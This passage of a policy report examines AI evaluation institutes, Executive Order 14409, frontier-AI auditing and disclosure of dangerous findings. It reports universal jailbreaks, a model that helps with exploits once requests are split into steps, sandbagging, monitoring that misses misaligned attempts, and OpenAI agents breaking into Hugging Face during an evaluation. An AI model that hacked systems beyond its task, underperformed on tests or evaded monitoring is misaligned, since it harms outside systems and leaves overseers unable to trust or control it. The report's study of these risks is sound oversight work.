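| Funding | About £66 million a year in 2025 | About $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year |
| Testing | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publications | Reports on individual models and on trends across them | Technical guidance and, since 2025, assessments of Chinese models |

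The testing figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI may evaluate the same model more than once, but the difference in funding is easier to interpret. Britain spends roughly five or six times as much, and says its institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST, of which only $10 million was for CAISI, according to U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The rest of CAISI's money comes from a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year just to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

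The detection rate depends on funding. Uplift studies require hundreds of participants, good elicitation requires engineers who could earn far more at the companies they test, and running a large model for weeks is expensive.

CAISI's political position has also been less secure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that one of its directors lasted only four days, and argues that establishing the centre in law would protect it from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the reported pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much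 the public sees.

In *CAISI Letter*, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected and asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The pause was short for Chinese models, since CAISI's assessment of another one is dated 8 July. But the centre had completed at least 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and the public has seen only a few. The individual assessments that NIST lists for 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese systems, which American companies have no reason to keep confidential.

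The British institute has published more general findings about the models it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but that this was getting harder. Expert testers took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. These results are useful to governments and rival developers because they show that no safeguard was reliable but that work on safeguards made a large difference. The institute could publish them without identifying either company.

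### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, gave the most important American testing role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks. The order's text (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but only as one of several bodies.

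A participating developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides based on the classified cyber tests. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together.

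Several features limit what this review can achieve. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet the terms. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Because the test is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is over the threshold, and it can avoid finding out by not asking.

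The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. However, the extra step would take time, and the review can last at most 30 days. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a company that receives a powerful model before its competitors gains an advantage.

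On 3 August the White House said that the agencies had met their deadline for designing the voluntary framework, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House has withheld the framework even though, unlike the benchmarks, it is not classified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers.

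Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Describing the exact hacking skills that worry the NSA might also help an attacker. Neither risk applies to the review procedure, so outsiders could safely know how long a review lasts, whether the government explains its decisions, and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Without this information, a company cannot tell whether its rivals face the same review.

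Meta was the most prominent American developer that had not sent models to CAISI, and its case shows how companies can come under pressure to join a voluntary scheme. On 4 August it attended a White House meeting to review the draft framework, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms (Fortune, 2026). In late September it signed the White House accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Staying out would have been conspicuous once all its main American rivals were taking part. But neither attending the meeting nor signing a general pledge shows that Meta has handed over a model.

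Companies may also fear what happens if they refuse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says it is "anybody's guess" what would follow if the 30 days ran out before the government had finished, or if the two sides disagreed about how to fix a problem. A developer could apparently release the model anyway but might face legal and financial retaliation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The order creates no licence, so a developer that ignored an objection would not violate it. But a company that sells to the government, needs export permission or hopes for favourable treatment may feel it has little choice.

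This mixture has drawbacks that neither a purely voluntary test nor a law would have. A law would tell companies what they must do and let them challenge a decision in court. Pressure without published rules does neither, and officials can apply it unevenly. It may also make companies less open. In June, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, an episode in which CAISI also played a part. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* then warned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. The paper recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what firms volunteer.

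### The international network and joint tests

Britain depends on access to models built mostly in the United States, and it has even less leverage over their developers than the US government does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the companies decide case by case who gets access and on what terms. Conner leaves open whether the August framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, the better funded of the two, could lose its pre-deployment access to American models even if the developers wanted to continue.

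The institutes also work together through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It began with ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like its members, it cannot compel a company to do anything, but it publishes shared testing practices and runs joint exercises. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. A later exercise tested models in ten languages, which matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. In 2025 members also tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. These tests covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities.

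These exercises have mainly helped testers compare methods. They have not been used to vet models before release, and it would be hard to use them that way, because a company that hesitates to share an unreleased model with one government is unlikely to share it with ten.

A second institute's test adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, a clean result from a test with an 80% detection rate lowers the chance of a dangerous ability from 10% to 2.3%. If another institute also gets a clean result from an equally good and fully independent test, the chance falls to 0.5%. But if both use the same questions and tools, the second may miss what the first missed, leaving the chance near 2.3%. Shared methods make results easier to compare but also make institutes more likely to make the same errors. The network's members would do better to agree on how to report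 results while keeping some of their tests different and private.

### Testing a model without its developer's agreement

When a developer publishes its model's weights, an institute can test the model without permission. CAISI has done this mainly with Chinese models. It assessed several DeepSeek models in 2025, and then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes as the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

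CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, gives the fullest public description of how CAISI works. Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI first reproduced two scores Z.ai had published. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models and concluded that its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

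CAISI's private tests were especially useful. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests measure somewhat different skills, so the wider gap does not prove that Z.ai trained its model on the public questions. But the public test alone would have made the two models look much closer than the private one suggests.

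The results on safeguards also depended on how CAISI asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as writing code for an attack, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack with no openly malicious purpose. An institute that had run only the first test would have reported good safeguards. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

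These findings describe the least that a determined user could get from the model. The abilities of an open-weight model matter more than its safeguards, because anyone who runs it on their own computers can retrain it to stop refusing and use it without filters.

Britain and the United States jointly tested a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, by having it attack a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the American lead is larger than the difference in steps suggests. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help once someone had directed it and given it access to the network.

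CAISI is an American agency, so it has an obvious national interest in what it publishes about the weaknesses of Chinese products. The finding on Kimi K3 is more credible because Britain participated and because anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the work. Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's tests of unreleased American models. CAISI therefore has the best access to models whose developers never agreed to cooperate, and the public has the best evidence about them.

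But tests of this kind usually come too late to prevent a release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out, and Z.ai could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. The institute can still warn hospitals, banks and software companies about the attacks to expect, and estimate how long they have before a stronger open model arrives. If open models trail the American frontier by four to eight months, defenders who are told today about a dangerous ability found in a closed American model have about that long to prepare. When a Chinese developer keeps a model's weights private, the institute has no agreement with the developer and no copy of the model, so it can test only what the company offers to the public.

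## Choosing outside auditors and judging their independence

An evaluation institute that can only test a company's model learns little about how the company behaves. It cannot tell whether managers ignored a warning, whether a thief could copy the weights, or whether the company is running a more dangerous model internally. If the company allows it, an outside auditor can investigate all of this.

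### Auditing a company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an auditor as someone who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information. Suppose a company says it never releases a model until its safety team has approved it. A tester could study the released model for months without learning whether this is true. An auditor would ask for the approval records, interview the people who signed them, and compare the approval dates with the release date.

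A test can also be accurate about a model but misleading about the company. The public model may have good safeguards while an internal one has few. The company may change the filters or add new tools after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may help with them once a program splits the work into many small steps. Stolen weights come without the product's filters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so even a thorough test of the company's public products would not have covered the circumstances of the break-in.

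Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records can reveal work the company has not mentioned. If a company can account for only 80% of its computing time, it may have kept poor records or trained a model it did not disclose.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply to a particular AI service in a particular setting, never to a developer in general. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the second use needs independent verification. They worry that concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophes will produce auditors who are good at answering developers' questions but of little help to a school or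 hospital. That concern is fair for buyers of AI products, but a school's auditor would have no reason to examine a model that the developer uses only internally, so frontier developers need company-wide audits too.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

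| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its interface, with filters on or off; the model's internal reasoning; some company documents | Undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, and differences between written policy and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
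| 3. High | Several years | Everything about all models, including training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor largely believes what the company tells it. Some other professions would not call this an audit. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

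At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats some of the company's own tests, confirms that customers are using the same model it examined, and checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. These checks are enough to catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not a determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

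Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $6 million, well under half of CAISI's annual budget. Finding enough qualified people is probably harder than finding the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people, including government staff, work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits or insure the companies, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

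An audit can also go out of date quickly, since leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the models' everyday behaviour. A certificate would lapse after any important change, although the field has not agreed on how big a change must be to count.

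### Who selects and pays

An auditor with excellent access may still soften its findings if the company can replace it. Kalkar and colleagues compare the current market for AI evaluations, in which companies choose and pay their evaluators, with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI company could likewise hire the more lenient of two honest auditors.

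A rule that the fee must not depend on the findings does little to protect an auditor's independence. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing those five years of work from 10% to 50%, the report costs the auditor an expected $2 million, twice this year's fee.

An auditor with many clients would depend less on each one. Other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six accord companies, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also work in other fields.

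A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can order a "skilled person" review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund and an independent administrator would assign the auditors. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. The company could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay when the auditor finished agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults.

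This scheme needs a law to make companies pay. The nearest voluntary model is probably the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust it cannot withdraw from, and the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. AI companies could fund auditors the same way without waiting for Congress. The auditors would be fairly secure at first, but the companies would regain their influence as the money ran out.

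Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, which want accurate estimates of risk because they bear the losses. They do not recommend any one model, since there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. But they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026, when the six accord companies are due to have hired their own auditors.

Letting a company choose its auditor has some merit, since the company has to trust the auditor with its secrets and its staff may tell a stranger very little. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a version of this argument shortly before the accord. He thinks a company's safety researchers would talk to evaluators they already know, but not to a team sent by the National Security Agency. He concedes that familiarity can make evaluators too friendly, and considers this a bigger danger while companies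 can decide whether to be evaluated at all. He expects that evaluators could be tougher if the government required evaluations.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues object that evaluators who work on a developer's terms will end up asking the developer's questions. They also want to stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they examine, a practice US law restricts for financial auditors. A large consultancy would need to keep its auditing and advisory work strictly separate.

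### Who can dismiss an auditor

A company that cannot choose its auditor may still be able to dismiss one. The Oversight Board's members have some protection against dismissal, because Meta does not hold their contracts and a separate group of trustees must agree before a member's contract can end early. An AI audit contract could run for a fixed term and let the company dismiss the auditor only for stated reasons, such as leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest, and only with the consent of someone outside the company. The same rule should cover withdrawal of access, because an auditor cannot do the job without it.

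Some auditors will deserve dismissal, but their clients are badly placed to judge which ones. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that decision to an oversight body that approves auditors but does no audits itself. It would check a random sample of their audits, the most important ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An auditor with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments while the body reviewed its status, and could lose its approval.

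### Who sees the report, and who may publish

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it was fair. Kalkar and colleagues would always send the full report to the oversight body as well, so that at least one outsider knew everything the company knew.

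Both papers propose letting the company correct factual errors before publication. A company could abuse this right by disputing every finding until people lost interest. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose sending technical disputes to a panel of other auditors and leaving any unresolved disagreement visible in the record.

A company can also avoid an unfavourable report by withholding evidence. An auditor that writes only about what it saw may produce a clean report on a company that showed it almost nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would allow "insufficient evidence" as a formal conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

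Readers also need to know the terms the auditor worked under. Most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential, although OpenAI has published extracts from some of its contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a minimum standard, AEF-1. Evaluators who follow it disclose their conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer. A company could adopt this standard now without revealing anything about its models.

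### Who approves the auditors

No established institution yet certifies auditors of frontier AI. In September 2026 California created an official designation for organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use designated organisations. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them.

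Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise financial auditors after scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw approval from those who do it badly. Kalkar and colleagues add that each approval should cover only certain kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically be approved to assess a model's hacking abilities.

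Many of the few people who understand frontier AI have worked for a developer and still own shares in one, so strict independence rules would exclude much of the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the client but let a recent employee do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Shared opinions are harder to regulate than financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter, and that nobody has a good way to measure this kind of conflict.

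### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 must now make these choices with little guidance. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four commitments. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

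| Commitment | What it involves | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
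| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and both sets of auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last date is the least firm because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by then.

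A company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will be checking. Because the standards are internal, each company could be left to decide what counts as passing. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could produce shared standards, but they have set no date for them.

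The accord also does not specify which models and offices an auditor may examine, or how thoroughly. Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A level 2 audit takes months, so a board committee that meets in January could have a level 1 report at best. None of the four commitments gives the auditor a right to publish, and companies face no penalty for missing the dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

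Trump has defended the accord as "morally binding" and says AI companies should police themselves. He also called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The best argument for it is that it brings in companies that had shown less interest in outside scrutiny. In January, Brundage and colleagues described Meta and xAI as inconsistent in their dealings with outside assessors, and both companies have now promised to hire an auditor. The accord also covers training, when a model can already do harm, while many earlier promises covered only release. It went from signatures to deadlines in a little over two months, probably much faster than Congress could pass a law.

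Ignoring a promise can be risky for a company even without a formal penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". As with the June order's voluntary reviews, companies may be unwilling to risk the consequences of refusing. Leicht calls this situation objectionable and would prefer a law, but doubted that Congress would pass one in time.

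Critics doubt that auditors can be independent of the companies that hire them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the accord risks devaluing independent verification because it endorses the arrangement that failed with credit ratings. The public also seems wary of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that these companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

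Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If the board chose the auditors, AI companies would no longer have the conflict of interest that comes from choosing their own, but there might be a new one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. A board chosen by the president might therefore find it hard to convince OpenAI's rivals that it was neutral. It would be more likely to convince them if its members had fixed terms and some were nominated by people outside both the industry and the administration.

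### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has gone further than most outside organisations in reviewing a developer's own case for the safety of its models. In early 2026 Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version of 3 March, and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed. It also promised another review if the published report contained changes that affected METR's opinions. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise win an auditor's approval for one document and publish another.

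METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After METR saw additional non-public material, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

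On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing unintended goals) was low. At that time, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a test of its public products would have missed the model that perhaps mattered most.

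METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an undetected attempt would succeed. The overall risk is 0.01%. If a more capable model would succeed one time in ten, with the other odds unchanged, the risk rises to 1%. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities for safety therefore needs a new assessment whenever they become more capable.

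METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have reached this conclusion, which is a good argument for giving auditors confidential material. METR's review is also an argument against pass-or-fail certificates, because a certificate would have recorded that METR agreed with Anthropic and left out nearly everything Anthropic needed to fix.

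Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing unflattering evidence with METR, which had publicly criticised the company five months earlier. But METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent.

### Depending on a client's staff

Auditors rely on employees as well as documents. Basu notes that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor would struggle to discover something like this without talking to the people who gave the warnings.

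On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

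Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a genuine safety concern and still send an outsider something the company has good reason to protect, such as details that would help an attacker. Without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable policy or punishing employees for being too frank. But the effect on an auditor may be similar either way. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less, and when they mention no problems, an auditor cannot easily tell whether there are none or the staff are afraid to speak.

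A company could reduce this fear by settling the rules before an audit begins. The contract could name the information that staff may share and the channel they should use, and let the auditor choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and suggest that developers promise not to retaliate against outside researchers who find flaws. A similar promise could cover employees who speak to an auditor in good faith. The company could still dismiss one of them during the audit or soon afterwards, for leaking secrets for example, but the contract could require it to show its evidence to the auditor and the independent board committee first.

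## Deciding what to publish and whom to warn

An auditor, evaluation institute or developer that finds a danger must decide whom to tell, in how much detail and in what order. It has four main audiences, and a detail that helps one can do harm if it reaches another.

| Audience | What it can do with a finding | Harm that disclosure can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Avoid a product, take precautions, put pressure on companies and politicians | Panic, or instructions that attackers can follow |
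| Governments | Ask a developer to limit access, alert hospitals and banks, pay for repairs | Officials may keep a flaw for spying, leak it, or punish the company that reported it |
| Defenders who can fix the weakness | Repair it before attackers find it | A leak before the repair, or more reports than they can handle |
| Rival developers | Check their own models for the same danger | They learn what is possible and speed up |

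Some organisations belong to more than one audience. Google, for example, makes a web browser in which an AI company may find a flaw, and it also competes with that company.

The usual compromise is to send the details to the defenders and tell everyone else only that a problem exists and how serious it is. This works best when the defenders are few and easy to identify.

### A warning about encryption

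In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption used across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single supplier can repair them. The warning had to be public because everyone who runs an affected system has to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and can withstand quantum computers.

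*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing series of public warnings about encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers said it was not practical. Two days later, the National Security Agency cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged everyone to upgrade their encryption immediately. The same day, the agency and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". People had therefore heard about a possible weakness in the new encryption and then been urged to adopt it sooner. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

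On 5 December the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm the public. The companies explained that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier finding. "People don't need to hoard food," a US official said. A neutral body with access to both companies' findings might have prevented some of the confusion by explaining on the first day which encryption was weak and how quickly to replace it.

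Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. This makes attacks harder, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are or how promptly the companies reported them. The secrecy may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could too.

### When a warning makes a rival speed up

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* examines what a rival can infer from a laboratory's decision to publish a warning, whereas race models usually study what happens when laboratories know each other's capabilities. In the paper's model, a laboratory tests its AI and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. More advanced laboratories find such evidence more often, so a warning is some evidence that the sender is ahead. Defenders take precautions in response, and a rival decides whether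 to bring forward its next investment, such as a training run.

The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| u | Chance of an advanced sender above which the rival gains by speeding up | 0.4 |
| K_H | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 4 |
| K_L | What a less advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 2 |
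| k | Cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | Varies |
| C | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 10 |
| b | The laboratory's benefit from warning, including any outside reward | 2.8 |
| x | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | To be found |
| z_H, z_L | Shares of advanced and less advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding | To be found |

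The value of u depends on what the rival gains and loses by speeding up. If it gains 10 when the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, and loses 4 either way, including the extra accident risk, it breaks even when the chance that the sender is advanced is 40%.

A laboratory reports if its benefit exceeds its cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction. The reporting rates are therefore:

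z_H = (b − K_H x)/C and z_L = (b − K_L x)/C, or zero if the result is negative

After a warning, the rival estimates the chance that the sender is advanced as:

q z_H / (q z_H + (1 − q) z_L)

If the rival never sped up, both types of laboratory would report 28% of the time. The rival's estimate would then be 60%, and it would want to speed up. But if it always sped up, advanced laboratories would stay silent, because reporting would lose them 4 and gain them 2.8. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. The only stable outcome is in between, where just enough advanced laboratories report to keep the rival's estimate at exactly 40%.

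The benefit at which acceleration becomes certain, written b†, is:

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6

Below this threshold, x = b/b†. A benefit of 2.8 is half of 5.6, so a warning has a 50% chance of making the rival speed up. (If q were no higher than u, warnings would never have this effect.)

| | b = 2.8 | b = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 8% | 16% |
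| Less advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | 50% | 100% |
| Accelerations per 100 dangerous findings | 6 | 24 |
| Rival's estimate that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |

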